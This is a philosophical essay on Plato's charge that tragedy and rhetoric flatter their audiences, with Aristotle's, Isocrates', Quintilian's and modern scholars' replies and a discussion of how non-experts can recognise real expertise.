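In the *Laws*, the Athenian who compared slave doctors with free ones imagines a contest, open to any kind of entertainment, with a prize for whoever gives the spectators most pleasure. If small children judged, he says, the puppet-showman would win. Older boys would choose the comedy, and educated women, young men and most of the public would choose the tragedy. Old men like himself would choose a recitation of Homer or Hesiod (658a–d). Each group is right about what it enjoys, so the result depends on who votes.

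The Athenian accepts the popular view that pleasure is the measure of music, provided it is the pleasure of the best and best-educated. He complains about the custom in Sicily and Italy of letting the spectators choose the winner by a show of hands. Poets there lowered their work to suit the spectators, so the audience ended up teaching the poets. This spoiled the audience's taste, because people never heard anything better than what they already liked. He thinks a judge should be the spectators' teacher, not their pupil.

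A little later in the *Laws*, the same speaker says that nobody should judge music by pleasure at all (668a). He argues that music represents things, so a judge has to know what a piece represents and whether the likeness is accurate. The two passages are consistent if the pleasure of educated people is only a sign that the music is good. But the Athenian also thinks that education is partly learning to enjoy the right music, so a city that does not yet know which music is right would have trouble finding educated judges.

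In the third book he tells a story of decline. Athenian audiences once listened in silence, and officials used a stick to keep boys and the crowd in order. Then composers began to mix hymns with dirges and to imitate the pipes on the harp, and they told people that music had no standard except the listener's pleasure. Audiences started shouting their verdicts, and Plato calls the result "theatrocracy", or rule by the theatre. The Athenian says a democracy of educated listeners would have done no great harm. But people who thought themselves experts on music soon thought themselves experts on everything, and stopped obeying their officials, their parents and the law.

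The complaint about Sicily is believable, since a popular vote can change what composers write, and their work can then change what the public likes. The story about lawlessness is much less believable, because audiences in many cities have booed composers and still obeyed the law.

### Tragedy as a speech to a crowd

Socrates approaches tragedy with elaborate respect and calls it stately and wonderful. The argument at 502b–d then goes like this:

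1. Tragedy is more concerned to gratify the spectators than to leave out what is pleasant but bad for them, or to include what is unpleasant but beneficial.
2. A practice of that kind is flattery.
3. Take away a poem's melody, rhythm and metre, and only speeches are left.
4. Poets address these speeches to a large crowd.
5. So poetry is a kind of public speaking, and tragedy is flattering rhetoric for an audience of men, women and children, slave and free.

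The third step leaves out the plot. Aristotle says in the *Poetics* that a poet is a maker of plots more than of verses, and that the works of the historian Herodotus would still be history if someone put them into metre. Without its verse, *Oedipus Tyrannus* would still be about a king who investigates a murder and discovers that he committed it. He addresses his speeches to the other characters and never asks the audience to vote on anything. Socrates could reply that people are also persuaded by what they overhear, perhaps more easily because nobody seems to be persuading them. That is a fair point about influence, but it does not show that a play is a speech.

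The first step is a claim about what tragic poets tried to do, and the evidence for it is mixed. In the 490s BC the poet Phrynichus staged a play about the Persian capture of Miletus, a city with close ties to Athens. According to Herodotus, the whole theatre wept, and the Athenians fined Phrynichus a thousand drachmas for reminding them of their own misfortunes. That gave later poets good reason to write about other people's misfortunes instead. But Euripides won first prize only four times in his lifetime, and in 415 he put on *Trojan Women*, about the captives of a fallen city, a few months after Athens had killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children. Whether or not he was thinking of Melos, it was a strange play to write if he only wanted to please.

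In Plato's *Ion*, the performer Ion plainly does judge his work by the crowd. He recites Homer for a living and watches the audience from the platform. He says that if they cry, he will laugh when he gets his money, and if they laugh, he will cry. He cannot explain his success. He claims to speak brilliantly about Homer but loses interest when anyone mentions another poet, and Socrates concludes that he works by divine inspiration and not by knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this ignorance matters mainly because poetry moves its audience.

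Some scholars doubt that Socrates means to condemn every tragedy. Trivigno (2009), in *Paratragedy in Plato's Gorgias*, points out that Callicles says only that tragedy is bent *more* on pleasure. Socrates soon allows that rhetoric could have a noble form, which tries to improve the citizens whether they enjoy it or not. He has just classed tragedy as rhetoric, so tragedy could have a noble form too.

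Trivigno's other evidence is Plato's borrowing from a tragedy. In a famous quarrel in Euripides' *Antiope*, a play now mostly lost, Zethus recommends a practical life, while his twin brother Amphion prefers music and thought. Callicles quotes Zethus when he tells Socrates to give up philosophy, and Socrates later says that he would have liked to pay him back with a speech of Amphion's (506b). A god appears at the end of the play to settle matters, and Trivigno thinks that the myth about the judgement of the dead, which Socrates tells at the end of the dialogue after failing to persuade Callicles, does the same job.

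The argument from rhetoric is the better one, because a single "more" from a man hurrying to finish is weak evidence. Plato may have used the *Antiope* because he admired it or because it was useful, and Trivigno acknowledges that Andrea Nightingale reads the borrowing as parody. Still, once Socrates has admitted that public speaking could improve people, he needs a further reason to think that plays never do.

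### The charge in the *Republic* and the offer that follows it

In the tenth book of the *Republic*, Socrates argues that the pleasure people take in poetry can harm them. A decent man who loses a son tries to bear it quietly. At the theatre the same man watches a hero wail and beat his breast, enjoys weeping along with him, and praises the poet who moved him most. He sees no harm in weeping over someone else's grief, but Socrates says that pity that has grown strong on other people's sufferings is hard to restrain in one's own (606b). He thinks comedy works the same way, because people who laugh at shameful jokes in the theatre gradually lose their shame about making them.

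This goes beyond the *Gorgias* by explaining how a painful story can gratify people, by satisfying a hunger for tears that they are ashamed to indulge at home. It also goes further by specifying a harm, so we can ask whether that harm occurs.

After banishing most poetry from his city, Socrates admits that he feels its charm and says he would gladly take it back if it could be defended. Admirers who are not poets may defend it in prose, but they must show that it is beneficial as well as pleasant (607d), which in effect means proving that it is not flattery.

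### Aristotle's defence

Aristotle's *Poetics* defines tragedy partly by its effect, which is to bring about the *catharsis* of emotions such as pity and fear through those emotions themselves. *Catharsis* can mean purging, cleansing or clarifying, and Aristotle does not say which he means. In the *Politics* he promises to explain the word more clearly in his work on poetry, but no explanation survives.

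The *Politics* gives the example of people subject to religious frenzy, who listen to frenzied sacred songs and afterwards become calm, as if they had taken a medical treatment. Aristotle thinks that people prone to pity and fear have a similar experience. On this reading he contradicts Plato directly, because the theatre relieves people of the emotions that Plato thought it strengthened.

The evidence on anger does not favor the purging theory. In Brad Bushman's *Does Venting Anger Feed or Extinguish the Flame?* (2002), students hit a punching bag while thinking about someone who had insulted their work. They ended up angrier and more aggressive than students who had sat quietly. This result is closer to Plato's prediction, although hitting a bag is not much like watching *Oedipus Tyrannus*, and pity may behave differently from anger.

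On another interpretation, tragedy trains the emotions. Aristotle believed that a good person feels pity and fear towards the right things and to the right degree. Writing about music, he also says that someone who gets used to feeling pleasure and pain at likenesses is close to feeling the same way about the real things. Plato says almost the same in the *Republic* and gives it as his reason for censorship. If both are right that habits formed in the theatre carry over into life, then whether a tragedy is good or bad for its audience depends on what it leads them to pity, and neither philosopher can condemn or defend tragedy as a whole.

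Plutarch says that Alexander of Pherae, a tyrant who buried men alive, once walked out in the middle of *Trojan Women*. Alexander sent word to the actor that he had no complaint about the performance, but was ashamed to let the citizens see him weep for Hecuba and Andromache when he had never pitied anyone he killed. The play had plainly shown him something about himself, but Plutarch does not report that he spared anyone because of it.

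Aristotle concedes that some poets flatter their audiences by giving the good characters a happy ending and the bad ones an unhappy one. He says people rank such plays highest because audiences are weak and poets write what the audience wishes for. He objects that this is the wrong pleasure for a tragedy, and so introduces a standard of success that Socrates overlooks. A playwright may cut a crowd-pleasing last scene because it ruins the plot, without considering whether the cut will morally improve the spectators. She is judging the play by how well its plot works, whereas the cook judges his work by applause and the doctor by people's welfare. This doesn't settle whether she benefits anyone, but "gratification" is a poor description of her aim.

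Aristotle gives music several uses, including education, *catharsis*, relaxation and leisure. He distinguishes leisure, which is the purpose of work, from rest, which prepares people for more work. Listening to good music is one of the things worth having leisure for. This reply to Plato questions the demand that music provide a further benefit. If enjoying fine music is part of living well, someone who provides it has already done people good, much as a friend does by being good company.

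But he agrees with Socrates about contests. He would not train free citizens to professional standards, because professionals play for their listeners' pleasure, which he considers vulgar.

### Learning from novels

Modern defenders of literature often take up Socrates' offer by arguing that literature teaches people to notice things. In *Love's Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum discusses a scene from Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl* in which a devoted father and daughter come to accept that they must live apart. The father does so by coming to see his daughter as a grown woman with passions of her own. Nussbaum argues that seeing her this way is itself a moral achievement, and that a summary such as "he respected her independence" leaves out most of it. Moral rules do not tell us when they apply, so we need practice in perceiving particular people accurately, and reading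 a novel can give us some.

Jerome Stolnitz, in *On the Cognitive Triviality of Art* (1992), complains that the truths people claim to learn from fiction are banal once stated. *Pride and Prejudice* teaches us that pride and prejudice can keep two attractive people apart, which we already knew. Nussbaum's claim that readers gain a skill is a good answer, because skills rarely sound impressive when described in a sentence. But we would then want evidence that readers use the skill on real people.

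The evidence that reading fiction helps people understand others is weak. In *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, Kidd and Castano (2013) had people read short passages and then tested how well they recognised other people's thoughts and feelings, for instance from photographs of eyes. Readers of literary fiction did better than readers of popular fiction or non-fiction. Panero and colleagues (2016) tried to repeat the result with nearly eight hundred people and found no such advantage. People who had read more fiction over their lives did score higher, but this may be because perceptive people are more drawn to fiction.

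Even a real improvement in reading faces would not be enough for Socrates, because swindlers need that skill too. The father in Nussbaum's example uses his perception to let his daughter go, but a worse man could have used the same perception to keep her. It seems likely that some novels have made some readers kinder, and most keen readers can name one. But this is much less than a general defence of literature, and a novelist can't be sure that her next book will do the same.

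### Whether harmless pleasure needs a defence

These defenders all accept that music and poetry must do some good beyond pleasing people. Suppose a piper plays at a wedding, thinking only of the guests' pleasure. The guests dance, and nobody is any wiser or healthier the next day. The piper is a flatterer by the wording at 501c, although it is hard to see what he has done wrong.

Plato seems to have reconsidered in the *Laws*, where the Athenian says that pleasure is the right standard for anything that does no harm and offers no benefit, truth or likeness worth mentioning. He calls this harmless pleasure "play" (667e). Aristotle also uses the phrase "harmless pleasure" and adds that amusement relieves the strain of work. Both statements fit Socrates' remark in the *Gorgias* that doctors let healthy people eat as they like.

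We can therefore excuse the piper even though he improves no one. He does not claim to be a doctor or a statesman, and the guests can look after their own good for an evening. Someone who serves only pleasure does little harm when others are looking after people's good.

Whether a pleasure is harmless depends on its effects, though, and the piper can't judge those by his own standard of success. One dance tune surely does nothing to a child's character, but the *Republic* is concerned with what a child hears every day for fifteen years. An entertainment that is harmless in itself can also take up hours that a person needed for sleep or friends, much as Socrates thought cosmetics made people neglect exercise. And a play is more than entertainment when its audience takes it as guidance about war or marriage, even if the author only wanted to attract an audience.

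## Whether rhetoric can be a genuine expertise

We can excuse a piper who only pleases his audience, because nobody relies on music for advice. It matters much more whether orators know what they are doing and care how it turns out, because they give advice that an Athenian audience could vote on the same day. Socrates says that orators lack both this knowledge and this concern. Teachers of rhetoric were still answering him five hundred years later, and they disagreed about which of his premises was false.

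### Gorgias and the patient

The best evidence that rhetoric is a genuine expertise is Gorgias' success with patients who had refused drugs or surgery when his brother Herodicus or another doctor recommended them. In Plato's *Gorgias*, he says he persuaded them "by no other art than that of rhetoric" (456b). Greek surgeons cut and burned without a reliable anaesthetic, so it was hard to persuade someone to have surgery.

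Gorgias persuades a patient to accept the treatment his doctor chose, which the patient would otherwise have refused. He goes straight on to boast that an orator would beat a doctor in a contest for the post of public physician, as if this showed the same thing, but an assembly that picks the orator gets a physician who knows no medicine.

The example of the patient also counts against Socrates' premise that orators aim at the pleasant and ignore the best, because Gorgias succeeded in getting the patient to agree to something painful but useful. His words may have been soothing, but that alone would not make them flattery.

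Socrates never says what he thinks of Gorgias persuading patients on a doctor's behalf. Dow (2024), in *What Is True Rhetoric in Plato's Gorgias?*, gives two reasons to treat this case separately. Gorgias is working under the doctor's direction, so medicine determines what he persuades the patient to do and why. He is also talking to one person rather than a crowd. In the assembly, where Gorgias' pupils hope to excel, the orator decides for himself what to recommend.

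Socrates' own argument is about crowds. He and Gorgias agree that an orator can convince a crowd but not teach it, and Socrates distinguishes convincing from teaching on the grounds that beliefs can be false but knowledge can't (454c–455a). A teacher of arithmetic also persuades his pupils, but they end up knowing the answer, so orators cannot claim persuasion in general as their speciality. When Gorgias says that the orator is more persuasive than the doctor "in a crowd" (459a), Socrates takes the crowd to be people who know nothing about health, since people who did know would believe the doctor.

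This shows that winning the vote is no evidence of medical knowledge, but the orator might still know how people come to be convinced. Herodicus knew medicine but did not know that, which is why he needed his brother. In the *Phaedrus*, Socrates imagines the art of speaking giving this answer to its critics (260d). It advises people to master the truth before they learn to speak, but boasts that even those who know the truth cannot convince others systematically without its help. Socrates calls the answer fair, provided that there really is such an art.

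Conviction without knowledge can be useful. The patient who trusted Gorgias recovered as well as one who understood surgery would have. But he would presumably have trusted Gorgias just as much if a quack had sent Gorgias to persuade him.

### Good skills in bad hands

Right after his boast, Gorgias defends rhetoric against a complaint nobody has made. He says people should use it as they would any competitive skill (456c–457c). If a trained boxer hits his parents, we should not hate or banish his trainer, because the trainer passed on the skill for just use and the pupil misused it. Likewise, only the orator who misuses rhetoric deserves the blame.

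Barney, in *Gorgias' Defense*, finds this speech funny because Gorgias has just promised that doctors and trainers will be his pupils' slaves. She compares it to the hurried warning at the end of a car commercial. Gorgias' comparison of rhetoric with boxing also fails. Boxers so rarely beat up their parents that no trainer could foresee it, but unjust speeches are common enough for Gorgias to have a defence ready, and he doesn't mention doing anything to prevent them.

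When Socrates asks about this, Gorgias says, with something of a shrug, that a pupil who did not know about justice would learn that from him too. By the end of the conversation he has committed himself to three claims:

1. Anyone who has learned rhetoric has learned justice.
2. Anyone who has learned justice acts justly.
3. Some people who have learned rhetoric act unjustly.

These claims cannot all be true, and a modern reader will probably drop the second, since plenty of people know what is just and do something else. Barney argues that Gorgias has a reason to accept it, because teaching justice would hardly excuse him if it did not make his pupils just. She thinks he contradicts himself because he wants rhetoric to be both a means of ruling over others and an expertise in justice that serves the whole city. A teacher who claimed only one of these for rhetoric could escape the refutation.

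Later writers mostly left out the trainer and extended the comparison to other good things. Isocrates, a younger contemporary of Gorgias who ran the best-known school of rhetoric in Athens, says in his *Nicocles* that people who condemn public speaking because some speakers lie ought to condemn wealth, strength and courage too. Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that everything good except virtue can do harm when misused, and that the most valuable things can do the most harm. Quintilian, who taught rhetoric in Rome in the first century AD, argues that by the same reasoning we would have to give up food, which often makes us ill, and houses, which sometimes collapse on the people inside.

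Barney thinks this is an effective answer to a charge Plato did not make. It refutes the belief that whatever can do harm is bad. Socrates objects to orators who do their job well by the usual standard, just as his objection to cooks is not that some of them poison people. According to Barney, defenders of a practice regularly turn criticism of it into criticism of a few bad practitioners, and they still do this in arguments about media and entertainment.

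Plato may not have objected to the comparison with strength and wealth. In the *Meno* and the *Euthydemus*, Socrates argues that such things do harm as well as good unless wisdom directs them, and that only wisdom is good in itself. This is hard to believe about health, but it would let Plato accept everything Isocrates says about wealth and still ask what wisdom directs the orator.

### Judgement without certainty

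Isocrates has a better reply. He denies Socrates' second premise, that an expert can give an account of what he does, at least in public affairs. In the *Antidosis*, a defence of his career that he wrote in his eighties, Isocrates says that human beings cannot know for certain what to do or say. He therefore calls people wise if their judgement usually hits on the best course, and he calls his own teaching "philosophy".

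In *Against the Sophists*, written when his school was new, Isocrates mocks teachers who treat speaking as a set of fixed rules, like spelling. Letters stay the same, but a speech that suited one debate may be useless in the next. He thinks that talent and practice matter most, and that teaching can improve a speaker but not create one. He says that good speaking takes a vigorous soul that is good at forming opinions. At 463a, Socrates describes the flatterer's soul in very similar terms, as bold and good at guessing, but he is criticizing what Isocrates praises. Some scholars suspect that Plato and Isocrates wrote these passages with one answering the other.

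Isocrates is right that cities cannot wait for certainty. If advisers needed a full account of their subject, nobody could advise the Athenians about anything, not even Socrates, who says he has no such knowledge. But Isocrates needs to give some reason to trust the judgement he teaches. People develop reliable intuition when cues are regular and feedback is prompt, and politics has little of either. Isocrates spent some forty years urging the Greeks to unite and attack Persia. They did so only after Philip of Macedon had defeated Athens, and it is hard to say whether that makes Isocrates a good judge.

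He also denies the third premise, that orators ignore what is best. He argues that anyone who wants to persuade people will take care of his character, because audiences believe those they respect. This is partly true, but audiences respond to a speaker's reputation, and some bad men have had excellent reputations.

### Explaining why speeches work

Aristotle accepts Socrates' standard for an expertise but denies the fourth premise, that rhetoricians can give no account of what they do. He begins the *Rhetoric* by calling rhetoric the counterpart of dialectic (argument by question and answer), deliberately departing from Socrates, who had called it the counterpart of cookery. Aristotle says that everyone tries to accuse others and defend themselves, some at random and others from habit. Since people in both groups sometimes succeed, he argues, we can investigate why, and he thinks everyone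 would agree that such an investigation is a task for an expertise.

Aristotle defines rhetoric as the ability to see, in each case, what could persuade. Speeches persuade through the speaker's apparent character, the feelings of the audience and the argument itself. He defines anger, for example, as a painful desire for revenge on someone who seems to have slighted us without justification, so an orator who wants angry jurors must show them that the defendant slighted them and had no right to. An orator who knows this can explain why his last speech worked, and can predict that the same speech will fail before jurors who think they deserved the slight.

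This is a very good answer to the charge that rhetoric is a knack. It doesn't answer the charge of flattery, because the same knowledge would serve someone who wanted to please a crowd or inflame it. Aristotle knows this. He says that we should be able to argue both sides of a question but should not persuade people of what is bad, and that we use the word "orator" both for a man with the skill and for a man with the wrong intentions. He adds that true and just things are naturally more persuasive than their opposites, other things being equal. That is a large qualification, because the two sides seldom have equally good speakers.

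Quintilian collects further objections to calling rhetoric an art. Untrained people can speak persuasively, orators cannot guarantee that they will win, and they argue for falsehoods. He answers the first two by comparison with other arts. People treated wounds before there was a science of medicine, and a pilot who loses his ship in a storm is still a pilot. He answers the third by saying that an orator who says something false need not believe it himself. His example is Cicero, who boasted of having thrown the jurors into darkness at the trial of Cluentius but was not deceived himself. This answer defends Cicero's claim to be an expert but somewhat weakens his claim to benefit the jury.

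Quintilian tries to defend rhetoric by insisting that only a good man can be an orator, which excludes flatterers. This protects the orator from criticism by definition, as Thrasymachus protects his ruler who never makes mistakes. But Quintilian also makes concessions that strongly support Socrates. He says that the people who judge cases are often ignorant, and that one must sometimes deceive them to keep them from going wrong. If all juries and assemblies consisted of wise men, he thinks, eloquence would have little use except to give pleasure.

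The boldest reply came from Aelius Aristides, a Greek orator of the second century AD, in a long defence of oratory addressed to Plato. He argues that even if rhetoric is not an expertise, it can still do good, because prophets and poets have no expertise either and do good by divine gift. He also quotes a dialogue by Aeschines, another follower of Socrates, in which Socrates says that he had no expertise with which to help Alcibiades but hoped to improve him through love. Aristides was ill for much of his life and took many of his treatments from dreams that he believed the healing god Asclepius had sent, so he was perhaps readier than most people to value help that nobody could explain.

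Aristides thus grants, for the sake of argument, that rhetoric is not an expertise, but denies that this is a disgrace. The example of the village healer shows that he is right, although Alcibiades is a poor example of someone improved by love. Aristides rejects the charge of flattery separately. He says people invented oratory to protect the weak from the strong, since those who can persuade each other have no need to fight. Even a flattering speech is better than a massacre, but Socrates was comparing orators with doctors, which is a higher standard.

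### The rhetoric Socrates praises

Socrates allows for a noble rhetoric that is not flattery, but only after Callicles objects that some orators do care about the citizens. He adds that Callicles has never seen an orator of this kind (503a–b). Later he describes an expert and good orator who considers how to bring justice and self-control into the citizens' souls in everything he says, gives or takes away (504d–e). Such an orator must be just and know what is just (508c).

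Callicles' candidates are Pericles and three other dead statesmen, whom Socrates rejects because they made the Athenians no better. He says they practised neither the true rhetoric, which would have kept the city from throwing them out, nor the flattering kind (517a). The second claim is puzzling, since he also says they served the city's appetites. Perhaps he means they weren't even good at flattery.

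Many readers have taken the true rhetoric to be a reformed kind of public speaking. According to Renaud's *Dialectic as True Rhetoric in Plato’s Gorgias*, Quintilian thought Plato was attacking only the rhetoric of his own time. Olympiodorus, a Platonist of the sixth century AD, also believed that Socrates allowed for a better kind. Among modern scholars, Terence Irwin connects the orator of 504d–e with the political system of the *Republic*.

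Dow thinks this is a mistake, and that the only true rhetoric Socrates believes in is his own philosophical conversation. Socrates borrows the idea of a better rhetoric from Callicles and spells it out to show that nobody has ever practised it. Throughout the dialogue he presents a choice between a life of speaking before the people and a life of philosophy (500c). If an honest orator could do the citizens good, there would be a third life to choose. Dow's best point is that Socrates refuses to speak in public himself. His motives are presumably better than those of Callicles, so he must object to more than the motives of the usual speakers.

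Socrates also claims at 521d to attempt the true art of politics. He immediately compares himself to a doctor on trial before children, whose accuser says that the doctor confuses his patients. People constantly made this complaint about Socrates but never about Pericles.

Dow is convincing about the life that Socrates chooses for himself. It is less clear that Socrates is describing conversation at 504d. An orator who makes gifts and confiscations sounds like someone with public office. Dow suggests that Socrates gives people a desire for virtue and takes away their false belief that they have knowledge, but this reading seems strained. In the closing myth Socrates also praises the statesman Aristides the Just, who had power and did not abuse it (526a–b). The simplest solution may be that at 504d Socrates describes a job that a public speaker could in principle do, and at 521d he says who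 is actually attempting it. As Dow acknowledges, the fact that no orator has yet done it doesn't prove that none could.

Socrates had earlier suggested to Polus two other uses for rhetoric (480b–481b). A wrongdoer should use it to accuse himself and his family, so that they receive the punishment that will cure them. Someone who wants to harm an enemy who has done wrong should use it to get the enemy acquitted, so that the enemy stays wicked for as long as possible. Dow takes these suggestions to be sincere but marginal, which seems right, since few defendants want to be convicted.

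Renaud agrees that Socrates' conversation is the true rhetoric, but includes much more in it than question and answer. His Socrates also uses irony, shame, stories and sometimes deliberately bad arguments, and differs from an ordinary orator in wanting to improve the listener. Renaud connects this with the *Phaedrus*, where rhetoric is a way of directing souls by speech, in private as well as in court, and requires knowledge of souls. To explain how Socrates can practise it while claiming to be ignorant, Renaud says that the knowledge it needs is mainly knowledge of the rules of discussion, such as consistency. That seems too little, because Socrates required the orator to know what is just (508c), and a man can be perfectly consistent without knowing that.

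### Speeches that teach

Crassus, a character in Cicero's *De oratore*, says he was struck most by how Plato seemed a supreme orator in the *Gorgias* while making fun of orators. Socrates asks Gorgias and Polus for short answers, then gives several long speeches himself. The last, the myth about the judgement of the dead, is the longest unbroken speech in the dialogue.

Irani, in *The Purpose of Rhetorical Form in Plato*, argues that this is not hypocrisy. Socrates distinguished persuasion that teaches from persuasion that merely convinces, and he never said that only short questions can teach. He excuses the length of his speech about cookery and the other counterfeits by saying that Polus had not understood the short version, and he offers Polus the same freedom (465e–466a). Even the story of the leaking jars, which doesn't persuade Callicles, gets him to say exactly what he thinks a pleasant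 life is, which cross-examination had failed to do.

Socrates says orators cannot teach because the crowd is too large and the time too short. If Irani is right, long speeches do not themselves prevent teaching. We might add that Polus could say he had not followed, whereas a juror had to vote even if he had not. A speech to a few people who can interrupt is closer to a lesson than the same speech in court.

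The final myth is harder to count as teaching. Irani thinks it deepens our understanding of how people benefit from Socrates' questioning, which Socrates pictures as a kind of punishment that improves the soul. Renaud thinks Socrates turns to the myth because argument has failed, and hopes to give Callicles a belief in place of knowledge. Renaud's explanation is more natural, because a story about judges in the underworld gives Callicles nothing he can check. Socrates even expects him to despise it as an old woman's tale (527a). So Socrates ends with the kind of persuasion he criticised orators for, though he uses it to recommend a life he believes is good.

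### Why Callicles holds out

By then Callicles has lost most of the arguments but changed his mind about very little. *Pleasure, Persuasion and the Good in Plato's "Gorgias"* (Moss, 2004) attributes this to the different effects of questioning and rhetoric on a listener's desires. People want to hear that their values and way of life are right, a desire that orators gratify and Socrates frustrates. Since most people confuse pleasure with benefit, they believe the orator and resist Socrates, just as the children prefer the cook.

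This fits Callicles well. When he says that Socrates seems to be right but has not convinced him, Socrates blames Callicles' love of the Athenian people (513c). A man starting a political career has a lot to lose by agreeing that popular approval is worth little. Socrates adds that Callicles would be persuaded if they examined the same questions more often and better.

Renaud blames Callicles for Socrates' failure to persuade him, saying that Callicles breaks the rules of discussion and is one of the incurable souls that the myth describes. This excuses Socrates too easily, because a doctor who declares every patient he fails to cure incurable will never find out whether something is wrong with his treatment.

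Callicles also had better reasons to resist Socrates than a wish to be flattered. Some of Socrates' arguments against hedonism were poor, and a person may sense that an argument is bad without being able to say where it goes wrong. Moss explains why people may reject good advice that hurts, but bad advice can hurt too, so their resistance is not evidence that the adviser is right.

### Making good advice welcome

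If Moss is right about listeners, someone who can benefit people is at a disadvantage unless he can also please them. Herodicus knew what his patient needed, but that knowledge would have been useless without Gorgias's persuasion. The Roman poet Lucretius, who put a difficult philosophy into verse, compared himself to doctors who smear honey round the rim of a cup so that children will drink the bitter medicine inside.

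Moss says that in the *Gorgias* Plato raises the possibility of using rhetoric in this way, to turn people's appetites to the service of philosophy, but ends by doubting that it would work. There is good reason for the doubt, because pleasing people works best when the expert needs only their consent. The child only has to swallow and the patient only has to lie still, and the treatment works however foolish their reasons for agreeing to it. But Socrates wants Callicles to care less about pleasure and applause. He could perhaps get Callicles to agree by flattering him, but the flattery would give Callicles more of both.

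Moss considers shame and admiration a more promising means. What is shameful looks bad to us, and this can overcome the attraction of a pleasure when reasoning has failed. The example of the catamite disturbed Callicles more than the argument about thirst did. But people mostly feel ashamed of what their neighbours condemn, so whoever appeals to shame also has to know whether the neighbours are right.

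A doctor who sweetens medicine with honey may start to put in less medicine if he finds that patients come back for the honey. In the *Statesman*, another late dialogue, Plato guards against this danger by making rhetoric subordinate to statesmanship. Rhetoric persuades crowds with stories and does not teach them, but the statesman, who knows what is good for the city, decides when to use it. Dow compares this arrangement with Gorgias' visits to the sick, where Herodicus chose the treatment and Gorgias chose only the words. The Athenian assembly had many speakers who could persuade as Gorgias did, but nobody whose knowledge of war and peace was as well established as a doctor's knowledge of surgery.

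## How people without an expertise can recognise it

Socrates doubts that the citizens in the Athenian assembly could have recognised a speaker who knew what was good for the city, even if there had been one. In the *Gorgias*, Plato has him imagine a doctor on trial before a jury of children, with a cook as prosecutor (521e–522c). The cook tells the children that the doctor has hurt every one of them by cutting and burning them, starving them and making them swallow bitter drinks, whereas the cook has always given them plenty of nice things to eat. The doctor can only answer that he did it for their health, and Socrates expects the children to respond with an uproar.

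In the shorter version he gave Polus, Socrates adds that the judges might equally be "men as foolish as boys" (464d–e), so the example is not really about age.

The children convict the doctor because he hurt them, but the pain doesn't show whether he helped them. Approval is evidence of benefit only if people approve more often when they have benefited than when they haven't. Suppose that half of all treatments help. If eight in ten patients are pleased when a treatment helps, and two in ten when it doesn't, a pleased patient has an 80 per cent chance of having been helped. If eight in ten are pleased either way, the chance stays at 50 per cent. Approval can even be evidence that a treatment didn't help. If one in ten children like the treatments that help and nine in ten like the ones that don't, a pleased child has only a 10 per cent chance of having been helped.

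Socrates assumes that the children on his jury judge a treatment by how it feels at the time, do not connect last week's bitter drink with this week's recovery, and have no parents to ask. Without these assumptions, the doctor would have a better chance. Shaw points out that health is more pleasant than illness, so even judges who care only about pleasure should favour a competent doctor more often than an incompetent one who uses the same painful methods. But they would have to wait for the results, and the cook brings his case while the children are still in pain from the doctor's cuts.

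The doctor's defence is also weaker than Socrates makes it sound. It is true, but a quack would say the same thing, and a jury of sensible adults would ask for proof.

### Teachers, buildings and patients

Socrates has already told Callicles what proof to ask for (514a–515b). If the two of them wanted to build walls or temples for the city, they should first ask who had taught them to build, then whether they had put up any private buildings and whether these were handsome or ugly. He expects a long record, with many buildings put up under good masters and many afterwards. Likewise, two men who wanted to be public physicians should ask each other whether anyone, slave or free, had ever recovered because of them. Skipping this private practice is like learning pottery by starting on a wine-jar, the pot on which a mistake wastes the most clay.

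Callicles is about to enter politics, so Socrates asks him to name one wicked person he has made good. Plato has Callicles reply only that Socrates is being contentious.

Socrates demands the same evidence in Plato's *Laches* (trans. Lamb, 1924), where two fathers want to know whether their sons should learn to fight in armour. The generals Nicias and Laches disagree, so the fathers ask Socrates for the deciding vote. He objects that they should decide by knowledge, not by majority vote. One father admits that if his son were training for a contest, he would listen to one man taught by a good trainer over the majority. Laches points out that some people become skilled without a teacher. Socrates agrees, but says nobody should trust such people until they can show several examples of good work.

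The demand for several cases is sensible, since anyone can be lucky once. Naming a teacher proves less. Polus could say that he had studied with Gorgias, but this would help only if we already knew that Gorgias had something to teach. Socrates therefore requires the teachers to be good men who have improved many young people, so the test still depends on somebody's results.

Socrates also has the would-be physicians ask about each other's health. This is weak evidence, because a healthy man may just have a strong constitution. A teacher's own character matters more when the subject is virtue. Laches is glad to learn from Socrates because he once saw him behave bravely in danger. But this is evidence only that Socrates is brave, and the fathers need someone who can make their sons brave.

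Laches himself judges by results, and does it rather well. The fathers have just watched Stesilaus give a display of fighting in armour, but Laches had seen him in a real sea-fight, armed with a scythe fixed to a spear. The scythe caught in the rigging of a passing ship, and Stesilaus ran along his own deck holding the shaft until he had to let go. Both crews laughed at him. One accident proves little about an art, but Laches adds that none of these instructors has ever distinguished himself in war, and that they will perform anywhere except Sparta.

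Their avoidance of Sparta is the better evidence. The Spartans cared most about war, and an instructor who won their respect could have made a fortune elsewhere. If the instructors stayed away, they probably expected good judges to see through them. A father can conclude this without knowing anything about armour, because he relies on the Spartans' knowledge.

Socrates applies the tests to himself and fails them. He says that he could never afford the sophists' fees, has had no teacher and has discovered nothing on his own, so he cannot say which general is right. At the end of the dialogue, he proposes that they all look for a teacher, himself included.

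### Whether it takes a doctor to recognise one

These tests assume that an outsider can tell when a patient has recovered or a boy has improved. In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. Lamb, 1927), Socrates argues that an outsider could not even tell a real doctor from an impostor (170a–171c). His companion Critias has defined temperance as a knowledge of knowledge, which would let people tell what they and others know and do not know. Such knowledge would be very useful, since a city that had it could give every task to someone who understood it. Socrates argues that it would not be enough:

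1. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge in its subject, which is health and disease.
2. So to test whether a man is a doctor, we must examine what he says and does about health and disease.
3. We must find out whether what he says is true and what he does is right.
4. Only someone who knows medicine can find this out.
5. So only a doctor can tell a doctor from an impostor.

If this is right, a patient would have to learn medicine before he could choose a doctor.

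The fourth premise is too strong, because people can often judge results without being able to judge the reasoning behind them. A patient cannot check what a doctor tells him about his liver, but he knows whether he can walk again, and anyone can see that something was wrong with a wall that has fallen down. Still, Socrates told Gorgias that many people look healthy when only a doctor or trainer could see that they are not. His argument is much harder to answer for hidden diseases, which are also the ones for which a patient most needs the right doctor.

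The argument is also awkward for Socrates. In the *Apology*, Plato's version of his defence speech, he says he has discovered that politicians, poets and craftsmen do not know the most important things, although he does not know them either. Shaw thinks that Socrates' true and consistent beliefs about value let him predict much of what an expert would say, so he notices when a supposed expert says something else.

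A simpler explanation, which does not require Socrates' own beliefs to be true, is that anyone who listens carefully can notice when a man contradicts himself. For example, we do not have to know any rhetoric to see that Gorgias' claims about teaching justice cannot all be true.

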